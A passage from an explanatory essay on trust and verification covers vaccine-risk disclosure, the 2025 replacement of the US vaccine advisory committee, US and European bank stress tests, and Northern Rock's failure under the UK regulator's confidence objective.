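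The calculation changes if people may find out. If discovery cut uptake by ten points in the next, equally dangerous epidemic, about 900 more people would die. Silence would then, on average, cause more deaths than it prevents if the chance of discovery were above 30%. In 2021 that chance was surely higher, because dozens of countries were using the same vaccines and sharing reports. Disclosure can also save lives immediately if it lets doctors give a different vaccine to those most at risk, as many countries did for younger adults.

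The weakest part of the argument for silence is the assumption that reassurance raises uptake. Reassurance did not raise it in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues, and Kerr and colleagues found that the persuasive NHS message did no better than the balanced one. Some doubt remains, because persuasion did win support for nuclear power.

The argument that candour eventually makes up for any initial loss of uptake is also weaker than its supporters suggest. It assumes that candour raises trust and that trust raises uptake of the next vaccine. Decent evidence supports the first assumption but not the second. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* reports an experiment with about 1,700 people that raised trust in science in one group. That group was slightly less willing to be vaccinated than the group with lower trust. People who trust authorities do get vaccinated more often,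 but perhaps for other reasons, such as politics or habit.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers only a few years. In the Philippines, confidence had begun to recover by 2019 but was still below its 2015 level, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*. Researchers know of no comparable country that hid a similar danger and escaped discovery, but they would not know about one if it existed.

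*Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that people call for openness for different reasons. Some expect it to increase uptake, some want to protect trust in science, and others think patients are entitled to the facts. Only the last reason holds regardless of what the experiments find. Vaccination is a medical procedure with a small risk, and in many countries the law requires doctors to explain such risks before a patient agrees.

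Open communication also has to be easy to understand. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people reported that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 61% felt that important information was missing, but 91% complained that the communication was hard to understand. Kerr and colleagues' balanced vaccine message was nearly twice as long as the NHS original, and readers found it slightly more effort to read.

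Kerr and colleagues point out that an authority could set out the vaccine's benefits, risks and uncertainties in full and still recommend it. They did not test this approach, which is close to what a good doctor does.

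## The replacement of the US vaccine advisory committee in 2025

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should have which vaccines. He said he did it to restore public trust. The removals changed who judged the evidence, unlike the experiments on vaccine messages, in which researchers changed what the public heard about it.

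### What the committee does

The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a vaccine in the United States. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) then advises the CDC on who should have it and when. The advice becomes official once the CDC's director accepts it. Insurers must generally cover recommended vaccines without charge, and a federal programme that provides about half of all childhood vaccines also covers them without charge, according to Think Global Health.

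ACIP works under a law on federal advisory committees that emphasises open meetings and public involvement, as *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* explains. By 2014 it had 15 voting members from outside the federal government, and 29 medical and other organisations sent representatives.

In 2010 the committee adopted GRADE, a widely used method for rating medical evidence. For a new infant vaccine, for example, a working group of committee members, CDC staff and outside experts gathers the studies on each important outcome, such as hospital admissions prevented or serious side effects. It rates the quality of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, which is lowered if, say, the trials were badly run or contradict each other, while evidence from observational studies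 starts with a low one. The group presents its findings at a public meeting, and the committee votes.

The committee considers the ratings when it votes but is not bound by them. In 2015 it could not grade all the evidence on a meningitis vaccine for people aged 16 to 23. It voted 14 to 1 to leave the choice to patients and their doctors, which is weaker than recommending the vaccine to everyone in that age group. This process counts as verification because a vaccine can lose its recommendation if the evidence is poor, and outsiders can compare the evidence with the vote.

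### Kennedy's reasons

In the health department's announcement (HHS, 2025), Kennedy put restoring trust "above any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda". In a *Wall Street Journal* article that HHS republished, he argued that conflicts of interest had turned the committee into "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He also objected that its working groups met in private.

The department also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

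Kennedy wrote that the country faced a "crisis of public trust", but he cited no survey and did not say what level of trust would count as success. Distrust of the CDC was real, as Salmon and colleagues had found around the Johnson & Johnson pause, but their survey does not show what caused it. People may have objected to the CDC's conduct during the pandemic, or believed the claims of anti-vaccine activists, of whom Kennedy was one of the best known. If distrust alone justifies replacing a committee, its opponents can get it replaced by spreading distrust.

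The charge that ACIP was a rubber stamp matters because a committee that never refuses anything provides little verification. Kennedy was wrong to write that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation for RotaShield, a vaccine against a diarrhoeal disease, after reports that it caused bowel obstructions in infants. In 2016 it advised against using the nasal-spray flu vaccine the following winter because it had worked poorly.

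### How common conflicts of interest were

Kennedy's strongest evidence came from a congressional investigation published in 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted on RotaShield guidelines in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. These ties could have biased them either way, because a competitor might want RotaShield to fail or might want rotavirus vaccination to become routine. Under the rules in the CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a conflict must now sit out votes on the company's products and on products that compete directly with the one involved in the conflict.

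Kennedy also said at his Senate confirmation hearing that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts, but in the article he said that 97% had left something out of their disclosure forms. The figure comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Ethics Program for Special Government Employees on Federal Advisory Committees* (2009), which covered forms filed in 2007 by members of all the CDC's advisory committees. Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC when the report came out, has said that the omissions were paperwork matters such as missing signatures.

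According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *OIG* (2009), the same report also found, more damagingly, that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the members. That was a good reason to reform the checks in 2009, but it is weak evidence about a committee most of whose members had joined in 2024.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025), Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie counted the conflicts that members declared at 99 ACIP voting meetings. The average share of members declaring a conflict at each meeting fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024.

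| | 2000–07 | 2008–15 | 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any declared conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research funding | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sat out a discussion or vote | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

About 14 members vote at a meeting, so 6.2% is less than one person. Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants, which are hard to avoid on a committee that includes people who have run vaccine trials.

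Even in the latest period, the number of members who recused themselves was only about a third of the number who declared a conflict. Kanter and colleagues point out that members may have declared past ties, or ties that did not count as conflicts under the rules. That could explain the gap, but an auditor could usefully check whether it does.

The study's larger weakness is that it counts only what members declared. Drug companies must separately report their payments to doctors to a federal database, where Reuters looked up the removed members. Six had received $80 or less in total between 2017 and 2023, while seven had received between $4,000 and $55,000 for consulting, speaking, travel or meals. The Washington Examiner's *Fired vaccine panel experts received thousands from Big Pharma* reported that seven had received more than $1,000 in consulting fees from vaccine makers. Yet only one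 of the 17 had declared a potential conflict to the committee, according to Think Global Health.

The payments don't show that anyone hid a conflict. Most of the members joined after the period the payments cover, and a past consulting fee need not concern a vaccine under discussion. The payments do give Kennedy an argument for stricter rules, such as a waiting period between taking a company's money and voting on its products, but not for removing someone who had received $80. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that his statement did not describe any conflict among the sitting members.

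But Kennedy's department had made his claims easier to check. In March 2025 the CDC put members' declarations since 2000 into a public database, which Kanter and colleagues used. Lurie, a former Food and Drug Administration official, agreed with Kennedy in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* that conflicts of interest matter, but said he was wrong to think they were common on these committees.

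### The new members and their votes

Kennedy named eight replacements in June 2025 and five more in September. One of the first eight withdrew before the first meeting. The appointees included Cody Meissner, a specialist in children's infectious diseases who had served on the committee before; Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician who had developed tools for the CDC's vaccine safety monitoring; and Vicky Pebsworth, a board member of a group that campaigns against vaccines. Kennedy acknowledged at a Senate hearing that several of his appointees had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine makers. This work is also a financial interest, but someone looking only for drug-company money would miss it.

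At its first meeting, the new committee considered flu vaccines containing thiomersal, a mercury-based preservative. CDC scientists would normally have presented their review of the evidence, but the committee instead heard from Lyn Redwood, formerly of the anti-vaccine group Kennedy had led, who told members that thiomersal was toxic to the brain. An earlier version of her slides had cited a study that did not exist. The committee voted to recommend only flu vaccines without the preservative.

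In September the committee stopped recommending a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four. Some evidence supported this, because the combined injection causes slightly more fever-related seizures than separate injections do. The committee also weakened its advice on Covid-19 vaccines.

On 5 December the committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and to make the decision depend on the mother's infection status. Meissner voted against the change, telling colleagues, "We are doing harm by changing this wording." The vote shows that Kennedy's appointees could disagree with one another, but not that the majority had weighed the evidence well.

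Some of the most important changes started outside the committee. In May 2025, before the removals, Kennedy announced on social media that the government would no longer recommend Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

The committee became harder to follow, despite Kennedy's promise of "radical transparency". In October 2025 the government laid off the committee's support staff, according to The Guardian's *Threat to US vaccines as CDC staff supporting key advisory panel* (2025), and most of the working groups, which Kennedy had criticized for meeting in private, had not met for months. The following February, a week before a planned meeting, the government had not published the legally required notice, according to Healthbeat's *Controversial CDC vaccine committee ‘in violation’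 of public meeting rule* (2026). Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, had already described the committee as "totally discredited" after it arranged to hear from a lawyer who criticises vaccines and has links to Kennedy.

### Objections and the court case

Medical societies had objected from the start. The head of the American Public Health Association called the removals a "coup", epocrates reported, and the president of the American Medical Association warned that vaccine-preventable diseases could return as vaccination rates fell. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own process for recommending vaccines (AAP, 2026), so parents could receive one answer from the government and another from their child's doctor. Few parents can assess the studies themselves, so many will follow whichever source they already trust.

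The academy and other groups also sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cut to the childhood schedule.

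The government appealed only against the bar on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to meet, because the court might block any new member too. Some of the appeal judges seemed uneasy about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed the lower-court judge to block the appointees, or what harm this was meant to prevent.

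By then the committee had not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third later that month. The government had removed the old committee and the court had stopped the new one, so the United States went through most of 2026 without a working federal committee to review new evidence on vaccines and vote on it in public.

### Trust that changes with the party in power

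Comparing how many Americans trusted the CDC before and after Kennedy's reform could be a badly misleading way to evaluate the reform, because many people judge a federal agency partly by who runs it.

Suppose the public is half Democrats and half Republicans. Before a change of government, 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans trust the CDC, so the average is 60%. Afterwards, 50% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans trust it. The average is still 60%, although many people have changed their minds. The new secretary could truthfully say that trust had risen by 30 points among Republicans, and the opposition that it had fallen by as much among Democrats.

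Both changes may be unrelated to the quality of the CDC's advice. If trust were warranted and both groups saw the same evidence, worse advice should reduce trust in both. That trust moved in opposite directions suggests people are responding to the party in charge or to different news. Some of the change could still be warranted. A Democrat who lost trust after reading that a presentation had cited a nonexistent study would have a good reason, and so would a Republican who gained trust because the CDC had published members' conflicts of interest.

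The meaning of the question can also change. Someone who said in 2024 that they distrusted the CDC may have been thinking of its scientists, while someone who says so in 2026 may distrust Kennedy and miss those scientists. A useful poll would ask the same people separate questions about CDC scientists, the health secretary, the advisory committee and their own doctor, using the same wording each time.

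A survey of the replacement's effect on trust would also have to cover vaccines, because Kennedy's aim was ambiguous. He wrote of lost confidence in health agencies, drug companies and vaccines. An agency that warned people about vaccines might gain the trust of those who already feared them but make everyone else more afraid. The agency might even lose trust overall, as the University of Copenhagen's experiment with the new official web page on autism suggests.

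### How to judge the reform

Changing a committee that people distrust can be reasonable, even if its advice is good. Suppose the old committee is right 95% of the time and 60% of people follow its advice, while a reformed one is right 90% of the time and 80% follow it. In every 100 cases, people follow good advice 57 times and bad advice 3 times under the old committee, compared with 72 and 8 times under the new one. The reform is worthwhile if following bad advice does less than three times as much harm as following good advice does good.

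Someone making this argument has to show that trust will rise and that the advice will not get much worse, and Kennedy showed neither. He assumed that people without ties to vaccine makers would judge better, but they might also know less about vaccines. A later poll could test only whether trust had risen.

Testing the quality of the advice is harder, but possible. Independent researchers could give old and new members disguised files on past vaccines, containing only the evidence available at the time. Some files would cover vaccines that later proved harmful, such as RotaShield, and others would cover vaccines that proved safe. The better panel would reject more of the harmful vaccines without rejecting more of the safe ones. Experts might recognise a famous case, so the files would need to include obscure ones.

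Members could also make forecasts before they vote. In the hepatitis B debate, each could have estimated how many more infants would be infected if fewer received the vaccine at birth, and how many side effects the change would prevent. If one member expected five more infections a year and another expected 500, health records would eventually show who was closer. Murphy's order set the policy aside after about three months, so its results will probably never clearly test the majority's judgement.

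## Bank stress tests in the United States and Europe

A bank is safer when its depositors trust it, because even a sound bank can fail if enough of them want their money back at once. An official who calms depositors may therefore make the reassurance come true. This gives bank regulators a better case for reassurance than the ministers who vouched for British beef had, because shoppers' trust does not make beef safer. Since 2009, regulators have also relied heavily on published stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

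### How a sound bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the classic theory of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Banks take deposits that people can withdraw at any time and lend the money for years. If a bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, it gets less than it would by waiting for borrowers to repay.

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000. Their bank has $20,000 in cash, plus loans that will bring in $90,000 next year, so it can cover the $100,000 it owes. But if it has to sell loans today, it gets only two-thirds of what they would bring in next year.

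| Depositors who withdraw now | Value of remaining loans next year | Owed to those who wait | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $1,000 |
| 40 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| 60 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $750 |
| 80 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |

A depositor can safely wait if they expect at most 40 people to withdraw, but should withdraw too if they expect more. Whichever expectation most depositors share will come true, even though the loans are equally good in both cases.

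Reassurance can save this bank, but not one whose loans will bring in only $60,000. That bank has $80,000 to cover $100,000 of deposits. If a regulator froze withdrawals at once and waited for the loans to be repaid, each depositor would get $800. If officials instead keep most depositors calm while 20 withdraw in full, the other 80 get $750 each. Depositors hear the same reassuring statement about both banks, so they cannot tell which one they have.

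Diamond and Dybvig favoured deposit insurance. If the government guarantees everyone's $1,000, nobody needs to queue to withdraw it. The guarantee costs the government nothing as long as the bank is sound but, unlike a soothing statement, is expensive if the bank is not. Insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is sound, so somebody else has to check. Insurance also usually leaves out large deposits and investors' short-term loans to banks, so these depositors and investors can still run.

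### The US test of 2009

In early 2009 many investors suspected that some of the largest American banks were insolvent, but they could not tell which. The usual capital figures did not help, because all 19 of the largest firms exceeded the legal minimum, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve and other regulators therefore tested all 19 at once.

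The regulators set two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one based on economists' average forecast and one considerably worse. Each firm estimated its own losses, but the regulators gave it ranges to work from. In the worse scenario, for example, the ranges were 3% to 4% for the safest mortgages and 21% to 28% for subprime ones. A firm could depart from these ranges only if it had evidence, and the regulators compared its answers with their own estimates. The five firms with the largest trading businesses also had to assume market shocks like those of late 2008.

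The worse scenario implied total losses of about $600 billion. Loans would lose 9.1% of their value over two years, a larger share than American banks had lost in any two years since 1920. To pass, a firm had to finish 2010 with capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. That capital could include some kinds of preferred shares, but common equity, which absorbs losses first, had to be at least 4% of risk-weighted assets.

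Ten of the 19 firms fell short. Based on their accounts for the end of 2008, they needed $185 billion more capital. Steps they had taken since then and better profits than expected reduced this to $75 billion, of which Bank of America needed $34 billion. Citigroup accounted for most of the reduction, as its shortfall fell from $93 billion to $5.5 billion, partly through a plan to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such an exchange brings in no new money but makes more of the existing money available to absorb losses.

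Regulators normally keep the results of bank examinations secret. This time they published them firm by firm and gave restoring confidence as one reason, although more than half of the firms had failed. In Geithner (2009), *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program*, the Treasury secretary promised that the tests would let individuals and markets judge the banks' strength.

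The government also promised money. A firm that fell short had 30 days to produce a plan and six months to carry it out. If it could not raise enough from private investors, it could apply to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) reported that by November the ten firms had added more than $77 billion of common equity. One of them, the car lender GMAC, still needed more public money.

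The Federal Reserve said that publishing the results helped increase public confidence. This is plausible, but the Fed was judging its own work, and bank shares had been recovering for two months before the results came out. The scenario was also less severe than it looked, because it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%. The banks survived partly because their loan losses were smaller than the regulators had assumed.

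### The European test of July 2010

A year later, Europeans feared that Greece or another government might default and bring down the banks that had lent to it. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated a test of 91 banks, which held about 65% of the EU banking system's assets. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven had failed and together needed only €3.5 billion in new capital.

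The American shortfall of $75 billion was about 1% of the tested firms' risk-weighted assets, while the European one was roughly 0.025%. The European test was easier to pass, so the two shortfalls are a poor measure of the banks' relative health. Its adverse scenario assumed that the EU's economy would stop growing in 2010 and shrink by 0.4% in 2011, after shrinking by 4.2% in 2009. CEBS also required total capital of 6% but set no separate minimum for common equity, which accounted for nearly all of the American shortfall. Under the European pass mark, the Federal Reserve would have found almost no shortfall.

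CEBS's treatment of government bonds was harder to defend. It assumed that Greek bonds would lose 23.1% of their value, Portuguese bonds 14.1% and German bonds 4.7%. But it applied these losses only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds the assets the bank expects to sell. A bank that keeps a bond until it matures gets all its money back unless the government defaults, and CEBS excluded default from the test. Morningstar's *Europe's Banks Sail Through Stress Test* criticised both choices at the time. Adrian Blundell-Wignall and Patrick Slovik of the OECD calculated that banks held most of their government debt outside the trading book.

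Suppose a bank had €10 billion of Greek bonds and expected to sell €1 billion of them and hold the rest to maturity. The test would have counted a loss of €231 million. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, private bondholders gave up 53.5% of the face value, which would have cost this bank €5.35 billion.

Two Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed the CEBS stress test in July 2010. In November the Irish government had to accept an international rescue of €85 billion, including up to €35 billion for its banks, and in December it took control of Allied Irish. The main causes were the banks' heavy lending to property developers and withdrawals by nervous depositors and lenders, rather than government bonds. CEBS had not tested whether banks could survive such withdrawals.

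The following year's official test showed how weak the Irish banks had been. Their average capital ratio was 6.2% at the end of 2010, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). Without the new capital they received in 2011, losses under the test's stress scenario would have wiped out their capital, reducing the ratio to −0.1%.

CEBS had been open about the limits of its work. It published the scenario and method, warned against complacency and noted that the results depended partly on €170 billion of government support. Anyone who read the details could have discounted the result, but most people heard the conclusion without the caveats, as with Southwood's report on BSE.

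### Dexia and the test of July 2011

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which had replaced CEBS, ran a tougher test in 2011. It assumed the economy would be 4% smaller than forecast and required core capital of 5%, a measure that excluded most of the weaker kinds of capital. Twenty of the 90 banks would have failed based on figures for the end of 2010, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion.

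But the banks knew the test was coming, and the EBA counted capital they raised by the end of April. They raised about €50 billion. Only eight banks then failed, with a combined shortfall of just €2.5 billion. Newspapers reported that almost every bank had passed, although much of the test's effect came before the results were published. A low number of failures can mean that a test was easy or that it led banks to raise capital beforehand, and both were true in 2011.

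| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Minimum capital after stress | 6%, including 4% common equity | 6% | 5% core capital |
| Firms that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Shortfall before recent repairs | $185 billion | Not reported | €26.8 billion |
| Final shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Source of public money, if needed | One national treasury | Each bank's own government | Each bank's own government |

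The EBA also made banks set money aside for government bonds outside the trading book. For bonds with the lowest rating short of default, it assumed a 36.15% chance of default and a 40% loss in a default, which gives an expected loss of about 14.5%. The bank with €9 billion of such bonds would have had to set aside €1.3 billion. The requirement was an improvement, but the expected loss was still far smaller than what Greece's creditors eventually lost.

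The EBA said its approach was consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. Testing a Greek default would have cast doubt on that commitment, and investors might have charged other weak governments more to borrow. The governments' reassurance about their bonds thus limited what regulators could learn about the banks that held them. Similarly, in the BSE crisis, ministers' confidence in beef gave inspectors less reason to look for spinal cord.

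Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, had one of the strongest results. The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* shows its capital ratio falling from 12.1% to 10.4%, twice the pass mark. Only about a fifth of the banks finished above 10%. Three months later Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke Dexia up. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and the three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing. Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011) quotes the *Financial Times* on the embarrassment of a bank that had come out of the test as "one of the safest banks in Europe".

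Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing it. The EBA had assumed that banks would pay more to borrow, but not that lenders would refuse them. Similarly, the test in the earlier example checked whether the bank's $110,000 would still cover its $100,000 of deposits after a recession, but not what would happen if 80 depositors asked for their money at once. The EBA could fairly reply that it had called the 5% threshold "necessary but not sufficient", and that no amount of capital guarantees that lenders will keep lending.

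In December 2011 the EBA examined the banks again, valuing government bonds at market prices and requiring core capital of 9%. It found a shortfall of €115 billion. Much of the increase came from the higher capital requirement, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the new figure was much closer to what investors feared.

### What investors learned from the results

If a stress test gives investors new information, share prices should move when the results come out, and they should move differently for strong and weak banks. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino looked for this effect in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) by comparing the share price movements of the firms in the 2009 American test with those of the whole market.

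Investors had largely worked out beforehand which firms would fall short, but not by how much. Shares of firms with larger shortfalls than expected did worse, as they should if investors' trust is warranted. The evidence is limited because it comes from 19 firms and a single set of announcements. It also concerns shareholders, who have more to lose from a weak bank than insured depositors do.

The European test of 2011 seems to have been informative too, despite the result for Dexia. Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti found in 2013 that share prices responded to its results and that investors had not fully anticipated them.

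The data that the EBA published with the results may help to explain this. The EBA's chair, Enria (2011), promised "unprecedented transparency" in his statement that day, *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results*. Banks disclosed how much they had lent to each government, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation with harsher assumptions. An analyst who expected Greece to repay only half its debt could look up a bank's Greek bonds and halve their value. Readers could therefore fail a bank on an assumption that the EBA could not use without contradicting European governments. A certificate or a CE mark does not let readers redo the assessment with their own assumptions.

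### When disclosure can do harm

Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014), conclude that disclosure is beneficial overall, because it helps investors discipline badly run banks and makes the financial system more stable. But they also describe ways it can do harm. Investors may overreact to an official result because each expects the others to react. They may also do less research of their own, which leaves regulators with less to learn from market prices. Banks may make worse decisions to do well in the test.

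Disclosure can also prevent weak banks from benefiting from the reputation of strong ones. Suppose there are ten banks, and investors will lend to a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 100. Strong banks have assets worth 120 and weak ones 70. If seven are strong and investors cannot tell them apart, the average is 105 and all ten can borrow. Publishing the stress test results then causes the three weak banks to fail. If only five are strong, the average is 95 and none can borrow, so publishing the results saves the five strong banks.

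On these figures, secrecy is useful in good times but ruinous in a crisis, when investors already fear the worst. This supports the decision to publish in 2009. The case for secrecy in good times is weaker than it seems, because secrecy lets the three weak banks borrow as cheaply as the strong ones, which gives them less reason to improve. If they get worse, the next crisis will be more expensive.

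*Runs versus Lemons* (2017), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, models how a government chooses how much to reveal about its banks' health. If it reveals little, investors are reluctant to lend to any bank, because it might be a bad one. If it reveals a lot, depositors may run on the banks that do badly. A government that can afford to rescue those banks can stop the runs, so it can safely conduct a more revealing stress test. It may even spend less in the end than a poorer government, because a revealing test gets lending going again.

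The model fits the history well. The United States published a harsh test and promised capital, and nobody expected its government to run out of money. European regulators had no common fund for the banks they were testing, so a weak Greek bank had to turn to the Greek government. Greek banks held 67% of the Greek government debt owned by all the banks in the 2011 test. A government default would therefore have ruined the banks and left the government unable to rescue them. But three tests are too few to prove the model, and the Europeans differed from the Americans in other ways, such as leaving much of the work to national regulators who may have wanted to protect their own banks.

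### The publication of the Federal Reserve's models

The United States has tested its largest banks regularly since the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2020, each bank's result has also helped determine how much capital it must hold, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Even a bank that passes comfortably may therefore have to hold more capital than a safer rival.

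The banks objected that they could not see how the Federal Reserve calculated their losses. In December 2024 their trade associations sued for a chance to comment on the models and scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations behind its 21 models every year, and to seek comments on each year's scenario and on important changes to the models. It argued that outsiders would find mistakes, banks could plan better and investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately.

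The Federal Reserve had published results since 2009, but this proposal showed banks most of the test in advance. Critics feared that this would encourage banks to game the test, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a real recession, but the model predicts 8% for one and only 5% for the other. A bank that moves $100 billion from the first kind to the second reduces its predicted loss on that money from $8 billion to $5 billion, while its real loss would still be $8 billion. An academic who noticed the error might report it, but the bank has more to gain by not reporting it.

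On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board adopted the changes by six votes to one. As Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, the board will also average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's measured loss of capital rises from three percentage points to five, its requirement will at first reflect a loss of four. This avoids sudden jumps caused by changes in the scenario, but delays the response when a bank really has become riskier.

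*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and only the worse result will count, which should make the test somewhat harder to game. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient.

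By June 2026 the stress test had much less effect on banks, because a bad result could not raise any bank's capital requirement that year. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) reports that the board had voted in February to keep requirements unchanged until 2027 while it considered comments on the models. All 32 banks passed. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the test "confirmed" that large banks could withstand a severe recession, since their capital fell by only 1.6 percentage points after $708 billion of hypothetical losses. The large banks then paid record sums to their shareholders.

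Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, calls the test increasingly hollow, 鲍 reports. Appel would stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it more flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 supports the case for more varied tests. Rising interest rates had caused heavy losses on the bank's bonds, many of which it had planned to hold to maturity, and depositors then tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The bank was not yet required to take the Federal Reserve's test. The test might have missed the problem anyway, because its scenarios are modelled on recessions, when interest rates typically fall.

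### Northern Rock and the market confidence objective

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), four objectives. The first was "maintaining confidence in the financial system". The others concerned public understanding, consumer protection and financial crime, and none of the four directly mentioned the soundness of banks.

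Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got most of its money from investors instead of savers. In August 2007 those investors stopped lending. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and by the next morning savers were queuing outside its branches. The authorities announced that the FSA judged Northern Rock solvent, with a good-quality loan book, but the queues continued. On 17 September the government guaranteed the bank's deposits, and the run soon ended.

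The savers had good reason to want more than a statement, because deposit insurance at the time covered all of the first £2,000 but only 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300. The guarantee removed that risk and would have cost the government a great deal if the bank's loans had turned out to be bad. Savers may also have calmed down for other reasons over the weekend, but the timing suggests that the guarantee reassured them after the statement had failed to.

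The FSA's internal auditors published a review of its supervision of Northern Rock in March 2008. They found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about weaknesses in its business model, that senior staff had not checked the supervisors' work properly, that too few people were assigned to the bank and that the FSA had not made full use of the information it had. In 2006 the FSA had decided to leave up to three years between full assessments of the bank, and it had not given the bank a programme for reducing its risks. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better work would have changed the outcome.

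The review did not blame the market confidence objective, and the record gives little reason to do so. Officials seem to have had few serious worries about Northern Rock, so the objective probably did not lead them to hide bad news about the bank. In June 2007 the FSA let the bank use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, and the bank then announced a higher dividend. Supervisors had also paid closer attention to other banks under the same objective, which suggests that its wording was not the main problem.

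The objective may still have done some harm. It gave supervisors no particular reason to worry about a bank that the public trusted, and most people trusted Northern Rock before August 2007. But other problems probably mattered more. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, a much larger bank, the FSA described years of political demands for "light touch" regulation, too few supervisors, and too little attention to whether banks had enough capital and ready cash.

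Parliament added a financial stability objective in 2010, then replaced the system with the Financial Services Act 2012. From April 2013 a new Prudential Regulation Authority had to promote the "safety and soundness" of banks, although the law does not require it to prevent every failure. A separate Financial Conduct Authority had to ensure that markets "function well". Neither has a general duty to maintain confidence. The effect of the new wording is hard to measure because Britain reorganised its regulators and raised capital requirements around the same time, but it did change what counts as success. In July 2007 the FSA could have pointed to Northern Rock's contented savers as evidence that it was meeting its first objective. A regulator responsible for the bank's safety and soundness would have had to examine how the bank was funded.

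## When a trust target rewards reassurance

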